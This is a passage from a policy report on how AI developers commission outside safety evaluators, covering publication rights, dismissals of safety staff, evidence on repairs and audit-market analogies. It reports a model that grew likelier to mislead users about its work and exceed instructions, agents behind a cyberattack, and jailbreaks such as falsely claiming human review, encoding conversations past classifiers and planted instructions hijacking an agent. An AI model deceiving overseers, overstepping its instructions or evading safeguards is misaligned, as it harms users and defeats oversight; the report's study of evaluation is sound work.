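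METR published an independent account of how the agents had behaved, but OpenAI wrote the account of what had gone wrong with its own safeguards. METR didn't see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of METR's work. This division of labour looks more like legitimation, since a company that only wanted to fix the problem would have had little reason to care who wrote which part.

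Legal protection is another possible reason. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An outside investigation can help a company argue that it responded responsibly, though a published report also gives the company's opponents material to use in court.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

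On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to admit embedded evaluators, the company named the consultancy Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's Faculty business would test the safeguards on Anthropic's models, assess whether the models act as Anthropic intends and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

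Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Neither sum is a fee paid to the other company. Spread evenly, each investment comes to at least $200 million a year, more than twice the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. If the companies spend this much, they could greatly enlarge a field of only a few dozen organisations.

Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty had its own record in safety, having worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic before Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy the firm. But eWeek's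 *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reports that the plan also made Faculty's chief executive the chief technology officer of all of Accenture. This may make it harder to keep the evaluators separate from the consultants who promote Claude.

An evaluator can have more to lose from its other business with a developer than from the evaluation fee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer will respond to a critical report by ending all business with the evaluator. An evaluator that earns $10 million from the evaluation and nothing else from the developer has an expected loss of $1 million. One that earns another $90 million from promoting the developer's products has an expected loss of $10 million. But a consultancy as large as Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small laboratory that depended on one developer might have to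 close.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on independence the same day, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to do five things:

- use evaluators who are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control;
- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose disagreements;
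- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms, with only narrow, time-limited redactions;
- protect them from retaliation, including the loss of funding, for unflattering conclusions;
- give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories ruled out ownership or control by a developer, payment that depends on the findings, and "other significant commercial business" with the developer, but they didn't object to direct payment itself. Accenture's work promoting Claude appears to count as such business, whatever Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Direct payment also makes it hard to guarantee an evaluator's funding after an unflattering report.

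Some signatories have an interest of their own, because their organizations could compete with Accenture for this kind of work. They include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI, and employees of METR and SecureBio. They signed in a personal capacity, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed too. The condition about other business is sensible whoever benefits from it.

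Anthropic had accepted part of the criticism in advance by saying that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company justified paying Accenture directly by the "importance and urgency of this work". Anthropic was candid about this, but it set no date for the change, and its admission doesn't reduce Accenture's conflict of interest in the meantime.

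Anthropic announced the deal quickly and chose a famous consultancy with a stake in Claude's sales, and both choices fit a legitimation motive. Accenture's corporate clients are also Anthropic's potential customers, and they may find a familiar name reassuring. But Accenture could also supply many trained people quickly, which few evaluators can, and embedded staff can watch a model during training, when their findings could still change it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the deal wasn't exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it wanted only a lenient examiner.

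### Who may publish what

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But in private negotiations as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

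Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

By 8 October, Anthropic's position had softened, according to one of the sources. A week later Anthropic announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

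SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also planned an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval. It said its partnerships with organizations other than METR, including Accenture, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

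The evaluator with the deepest access therefore takes no money from Anthropic, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic turned to Accenture mainly to avoid a stricter examiner. But Anthropic decides who gets more access, and it has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with people who will see valuable secrets, though it also gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic while writing the review.

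On 5 November, METR released an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR reports that it led to worries about AI systems building their own successors and to calls for new regulation. A wish to reassure people does not easily explain why Anthropic allowed the report. However, the report may have harmed Anthropic less than it would have harmed another developer, because Amodei was already arguing publicly that the industry should slow down.

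### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees, who can point them to undocumented problems. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking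 to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Wang gave a different account, writing that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

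OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said that all three had violated policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that many of their colleagues worked productively with outside safety organisations. METR declined to comment.

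The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. OpenAI's wording implies that work with an outside group was part of its complaint. The first report in *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also cited people who said that OpenAI suspected the three of sharing confidential information with such a group. The two sides dispute whether anyone broke a rule and whether that was OpenAI's real reason for the firings. A company may fairly dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a respected evaluator, and it may have good reasons not to publish personnel files. The former employees have their reputations to defend. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts.

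The case still shows that a commission can become less useful even if the contract doesn't change. Whichever side is right about these dismissals, employees will probably say less to an evaluator if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. The three dismissed employees warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. It is not known how many of their former colleagues have become more cautious.

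Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. On 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of its first four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which fits a risk management motive well.

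The assessors will have more time than SecureBio had with Astra. thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 working days of labour, compared with 18 days for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because a developer's systems change quickly.

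Conversations with employees remain tightly controlled. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

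A written rule like this could protect employees, since those on the list know they are allowed to talk to Apollo. Korbak complained that OpenAI never told him what he had done wrong. But anyone who isn't on the list has to tell OpenAI that they want to talk, which may discourage people who are concerned about OpenAI's management. The signatories of the Forum's letter had asked for candid and direct conversations with relevant staff, and Apollo's terms fall short of that.

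## What happens after an evaluation finds a problem

Better access to staff and records helps evaluators find problems, but safety improves only when someone acts on the findings. A developer that commissions evaluations to manage risk should change its plans when the results are bad. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of such changes.

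### How often developers responded in public

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible hazard credible by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

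This standard makes it hard for developers to dismiss the findings as irrelevant, but it probably excludes most findings about bias or pollution, since the frameworks mainly concern catastrophes. Many frameworks are vague, so careful readers could disagree about borderline cases.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record, and they found one for the other 25.

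A company counted as having responded only if it published a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For example, suppose an evaluator reports that a company's model gives dangerous advice about viruses, and the company adds a filter. This counts as a response if the company writes that it added the filter because of the report, but not if it writes only that it is always improving its safeguards.

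The attribution rule is strict, but without it the study would have credited evaluators with changes they didn't cause. If a developer updates its safeguards every month, an update will follow every finding within a month, even if nobody at the company has read the report.

Policymakers also did little with the findings. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

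The Belfer Center researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than saying developers ignore 86% of serious problems, and the difference matters a great deal for judging their motives.

### Why a developer might say nothing

A developer may have fixed the problem without announcing it. If developers had privately fixed 65 of the 154, they would have dealt with just over half of the significant findings, but the study's figures would be the same. Developers have a legitimate reason for this secrecy, because describing a fix can help attackers find similar flaws that are still open.

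In September 2025, the security company Radware reported that hackers could have used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to extract data from users' Gmail accounts. OpenAI patched the flaw, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025), which cites Radware's researchers. Under the Belfer rules, the patch would count as silence unless OpenAI also published its own account and credited Radware.

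The study's measure therefore combines whether a developer acted with whether it publicly credited an outsider. A developer that only wanted to manage risk would have no particular reason to give credit. One that wanted approval might announce a fix if people already knew about the flaw, but otherwise the announcement would mostly draw attention to the flaw. So the 86% is roughly what we might see under either motive.

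The sample of published findings is also skewed in both directions. When a tester reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before release, the flaw may never appear in a published report, so the study would miss some of the cases where evaluation worked best. It would also miss findings that developers buried. Charnock and colleagues warn that an exit clause, which lets a developer pull out of a published assessment, can reduce public disclosure to a statement that the review took place.

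Governments withhold findings too. In October 2024, the US standards agency NIST helped run a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. The report was never published, and people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies may have fixed some of the flaws, but the public can't check whether they did.

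Who asked for the evaluation also matters, but the 86% combines all the reports. A developer that commissioned a test knows a result is coming and can assign staff to deal with it, whereas an academic who tests a public model may never contact the developer. Suppose 60 of the 179 significant findings came from tests that developers had requested or helped with. If developers responded to 20 of those and five of the other 119, the response rates would be 33% and 4%, and developers would appear to take their own commissions fairly seriously. If they instead responded to eight of the 60 and 17 of the 119, the rates would be 13% and 14%, and commissioning would appear to make no difference. Both cases give 25 responses out of 179, so separate rates would be more useful than the overall rate for understanding why developers commission evaluations.

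Some developers may not have known about the problem. Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that independent researchers lack legal protection and an agreed way to report flaws. Many therefore report nothing, or tell one developer about a flaw that affects several. Publication helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the right engineer reads the report or can reproduce the flaw. Some developers may also have lacked time. One that learned of a problem at the end of August 2026 had less than three months to fix it and write about it before the study came out.

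Developers tend to reply when someone with authority asks them to. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at a senator's request. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four companies sent written responses describing their work on safeguards. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed.

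These replies show that developers will engage with a test they didn't ask for. But the replies describe work on safeguards only in general terms, and the GAO withheld its methods for safety reasons, so readers can't match repairs to flaws. Even a developer that fixed every flaw might have trouble proving it.

### Flaws that developers repaired

The best evidence of fixes comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 about their voluntary work with the British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI.

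OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. An attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which planted instructions take over the agent, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

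That was fast, but it came after release. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws later, while attacking the version customers were already using.

AISI's work on biological misuse started earlier, in May 2025, when it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that normally banned accounts like theirs. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

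Anthropic had US CAISI and UK AISI test the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards for many different harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. It used findings from before and after deployment but doesn't date each repair.

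The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include. OpenAI doesn't say how many of AISI's reports it left unresolved. But AISI endorsed the general picture in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which confirms that both companies gave it deep access, including to non-public tools, and refers readers to their posts. OpenAI also reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

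The weekly meetings, custom test versions and redesigned safeguards are good evidence of a risk management motive, because they took far more effort than publicity required and most of the work took place months before the public heard about it. The posts also helped the companies' reputations, and OpenAI lists trust among the benefits. Neither post mentions rescheduling a launch because of what the institutes found.

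Blocking individual attacks doesn't necessarily make a system secure. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks reported to it before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, according to security vendor Penligent's account of the system card. A very cautious developer that waited for a round in which AISI found none might never have released the model, since AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

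Fixing flaws before release also requires letting someone test the model first. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. ITPro relays reports that neither company showed these models to AISI before launch. If so, any flaws that only AISI would have noticed were still in the models at release.

### Delayed and restricted releases

Delaying a model's release costs a company far more than blocking an attack, so a delay is stronger evidence than a block that an evaluation's result mattered. The companies themselves initiated most of the publicly known delays.

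On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that in internal testing, the model had become more likely to mislead users about what it had done and to go beyond its instructions without asking.

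Theory suggests that the best evidence of risk management would be a delay caused by a private test that no law required, and this case comes close. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay. It made the announcement the day before AI executives met President Trump, after weeks of bad publicity about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. An agent that lies about its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem even if it cared little about the public.

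In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was unhappy with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company, rather than an outsider, therefore judges whether it has made enough progress to end the delay.

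Anthropic had already restricted a release in April, when it gave Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at exposing security flaws. According to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners by 12 June and lifted the ban on 30 June. Later in June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this after OpenAI showed it the models' capabilities and the launch plans. Evidence about capabilities may well have influenced officials in both cases, but the stated reasons were national security and a government request, not an evaluator's finding.

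Examples of developers publicly attributing a delay to an outside evaluation are hard to find. Evaluators may have contributed to some delays without getting credit, but the timing of their work is a simpler explanation. When an outside evaluator comes in as late as SecureBio did with Astra, the developer has usually run its own tests and told its staff when to expect the launch.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that he didn't expect the results of companies' dangerous-capability evaluations to have much effect on their safeguards or release decisions. The repairs announced three months later suggest he was too pessimistic about safeguards, at least where testers attack them directly. GPT-6.1 Astra weakens his claim about release decisions, but it is one model and the evidence was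 internal.

### The promises of 2023

Researchers have also checked whether companies keep broader promises about safety. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find flaws. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. For each indicator, a company got a point only if the researchers found a document showing that the company met it.

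The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had only about five months to act, compared with 17 for the first signatories. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst at protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

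As in the Belfer study, a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and companies have obvious reasons not to publish details of their security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep a promise without publishing the evidence. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports a similar complaint from Google DeepMind about a different scorecard, which the non-profit SaferAI based on published safety frameworks. Google DeepMind objected that the scores didn't take account of all its safety work. This may be true, but Google DeepMind is best placed to publish the missing information.

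The indicators reveal more about motive than the scores do. Three measure whether employees attack the company's models, whether outsiders do, and whether the attacks cover the main risks. Another measures whether the company reports on the tests it used to decide that a model was fit to release. None measures whether the company ever changed a model or a release because of a bad result, so a company could have earned full marks for testing while ignoring everything the testers found. The researchers took the wording of every indicator from the commitments, so this omission comes from what the White House and the companies agreed.

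The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because some companies were already testing their models before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

These scores are now out of date, and the later scorecards cover different promises, so they don't form a trend. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies that made commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not publicly met every part of them by the February 2025 deadline. In July 2026 no company got an overall grade above C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

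### What the responses suggest about motive

As far as is known, developers have mostly responded to outside findings with fixes they could make without delaying a launch. In theory, a developer that bears only a small part of the harm it might cause would behave this way, because it gains from finding flaws it can easily fix but not from finding reasons to hold a model back.

Risk management motivates some commissions, particularly long collaborations on safeguards. A developer that redesigns its safeguards after a test doesn't fit pure decoupling, where a company keeps evaluation entirely apart from its decisions. Compliance explains little of the work with AISI and CAISI, which was voluntary. There is much weaker evidence that developers commission outside evaluations to help them decide whether to release a model at all. They seem to base that decision mainly on their own staff's evidence,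 and an outside test in the last week before launch may serve largely to reassure people.

This interpretation relies heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which published the most about their repairs. A developer that published nothing might do better or worse.

Companies' private records could settle much of this. If companies logged when the evaluator reported each outside finding, what the developer changed and whether a retest succeeded, those logs would show how many of the 154 silent cases were repaired without public notice. Minutes of release meetings would show whether anyone proposed a delay because of an outside result, and whether the company had already set the launch date.

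Researchers would learn most by comparing findings that the developer expected to become public with equally serious ones that it expected to stay private. If a developer fixed 80% of the first group within a month and 30% of the second, the gap would be hard to explain without a concern for reputation. If it fixed both at the same rate, risk management would be the better explanation. Researchers would also have to match the findings by how hard they are to fix, because evaluators may publish the flaws that are easiest to fix.

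For its assessment inside OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo is to receive flagged model behaviours and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, thezvi reports. This should let Apollo check what OpenAI did about problems that OpenAI's own monitors caught, but not how it treated other evaluators' findings.

Outside inspection of repairs is routine in some older industries. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, makes much the same point. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior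 without a complementary suite of tools".

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the evaluator's full report, including the confidential parts, at the same time as the company. They also propose publishing anonymous, combined results on matters such as recurring failures. If those results included the share of serious findings that developers had fixed and how long the fixes took, the public could learn whether evaluations lead to fixes without learning how to exploit the flaws.

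## Experiments on who pays the auditor and whom the public trusts

Records of repairs would show what developers do about bad findings, but not how often evaluators soften findings to please the company that hired them. To measure that, researchers have to compare evaluators working under different arrangements, ideally assigned at random. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI. The best one comes from pollution audits in India, and studies of bond ratings and car inspections add weaker evidence.

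### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. On paper, an auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories could shop for a lenient auditor, and the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the results were unreliable. Factories also paid suspiciously little, about $480 per audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about $800.

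Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half at random for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
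- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings closely matched the colleges' readings.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the usual system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of it.

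| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms also reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. So the improvement came from the same firms reporting differently when the client no longer hired them, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

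Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it roughly halves if the top 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because an honest audit report exposed the dirtiest factories to the greatest risk of severe penalties. The board usually cut off a factory's electricity or threatened to close it when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did so when pollution was slightly over.

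The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They expected the changes to depend on one another. If a central pool paid auditors but factories still chose them, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped when the bonus began. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, describes the experiment as a comparison between payment by the audited firm and payment from a common pool. That leaves out the other three changes and makes the case for pooled payment look stronger than it is.

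Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a choice. Factories again pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they can't pick the auditor. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they don't address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

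### Bond ratings and car inspections

In July 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had done this four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

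Nobody assigned the payment models at random, but a general improvement in the bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings. In addition, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid high fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the payments caused the rise. The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category, but it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

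More recent evidence is less clear. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. An agency's methods and reputation can therefore matter more than who pays it.

Having investors pay for ratings may only change the direction of the bias, because investors have their own interests too. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), graduate business students played analysts at an investor-paid agency. The researchers varied whether an important client stood to gain from good or bad news about the company being rated. The students tended to give ratings that suited the client, though less so when the company had sophisticated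 investors who would probably scrutinise the rating.

An evaluator's other business with the company it evaluates can matter too. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, found that Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that also bought other services from them. These issuers defaulted more often, so their higher ratings didn't reflect lower risk. Both effects grew with the amount the issuers paid for those services. This is probably the closest evidence on the conflict Accenture faces when it evaluates Anthropic's models while promoting them to clients.

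Car inspections show that competition can make examiners more lenient when customers choose them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. A garage that passed a car with excessive emissions could hope for years of repair work from its owner. Leniency rose more with competition at new garages than at established ones, and more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. The study is observational, but differences between cars seem unlikely to explain this whole pattern.

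This complicates AI policy, because almost everyone who writes about AI audits wants more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. More evaluators would ease the shortage, but if developers still choose among them, new organisations may compete for their first clients by being lenient.

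### How much carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that wants another contract has much the same incentive to please its client as an auditor in Gujarat had. It also has more room to be lenient, because the Gujarat auditors were measuring physical quantities with standard methods. Other differences make it hard to predict how much a similar reform would achieve.

Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of possible clients, but a frontier AI evaluator may have half a dozen, so it could lose much of its market by offending one developer. But each evaluator is also better known, and a reputation for honesty may be worth more. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated audit markets can give better incentives, but add that American experience shows concentration isn't enough without oversight.

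Access is a bigger difference. A factory that skipped its audit risked closure, and once inside, an auditor could take a sample from the waste pipe. A developer can usually refuse to show an outsider its unreleased model, so even METR, which takes no fees, depends on developers' goodwill. Paying every evaluator from a central pool would not remove this dependence.

AI models also have no agreed pass mark. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a second team could show that a report was false. Brundage and colleagues point out that the pass criteria for AI models are often implicit. An evaluator that wants to please a developer can choose an easy test or mild wording, and someone who repeated its measurements would find no error. Back-checks would work for some AI evaluations, such as a model's score on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget, but much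 less well for a judgement that a developer's safety case is convincing.

More honest reports might also change behavior less in AI than they did in Gujarat. The factories there cut pollution because the board punished the worst offenders, while the Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers took binding action on only one of 211 adverse findings. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients will skew their results, but it is a poor guide to how much safer AI would become if they stopped.

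In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the evidence on alternatives to having auditees pay for their own audits as limited and called for research. Researchers could run an experiment by planting flaws in open models, which would not require a developer's permission, and giving the models to professional AI evaluators. They would randomly assign each evaluator to work either for a client that hoped for a clean report and might hire the evaluator again, or for a central body that assigned the work.

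The main obstacle is that the field is small. Suppose that evaluators chosen by the client missed 30% of the planted flaws and other evaluators missed 15%. With one flaw per evaluation, researchers would need about 240 evaluations, 120 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 75 system cards examined in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* cite only about 166 outside evaluations. Planting several flaws in each model would reduce the number needed somewhat. The evaluators would also probably have to know they were in a study, which might make them more careful than usual.

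### Whom the public wants to test AI

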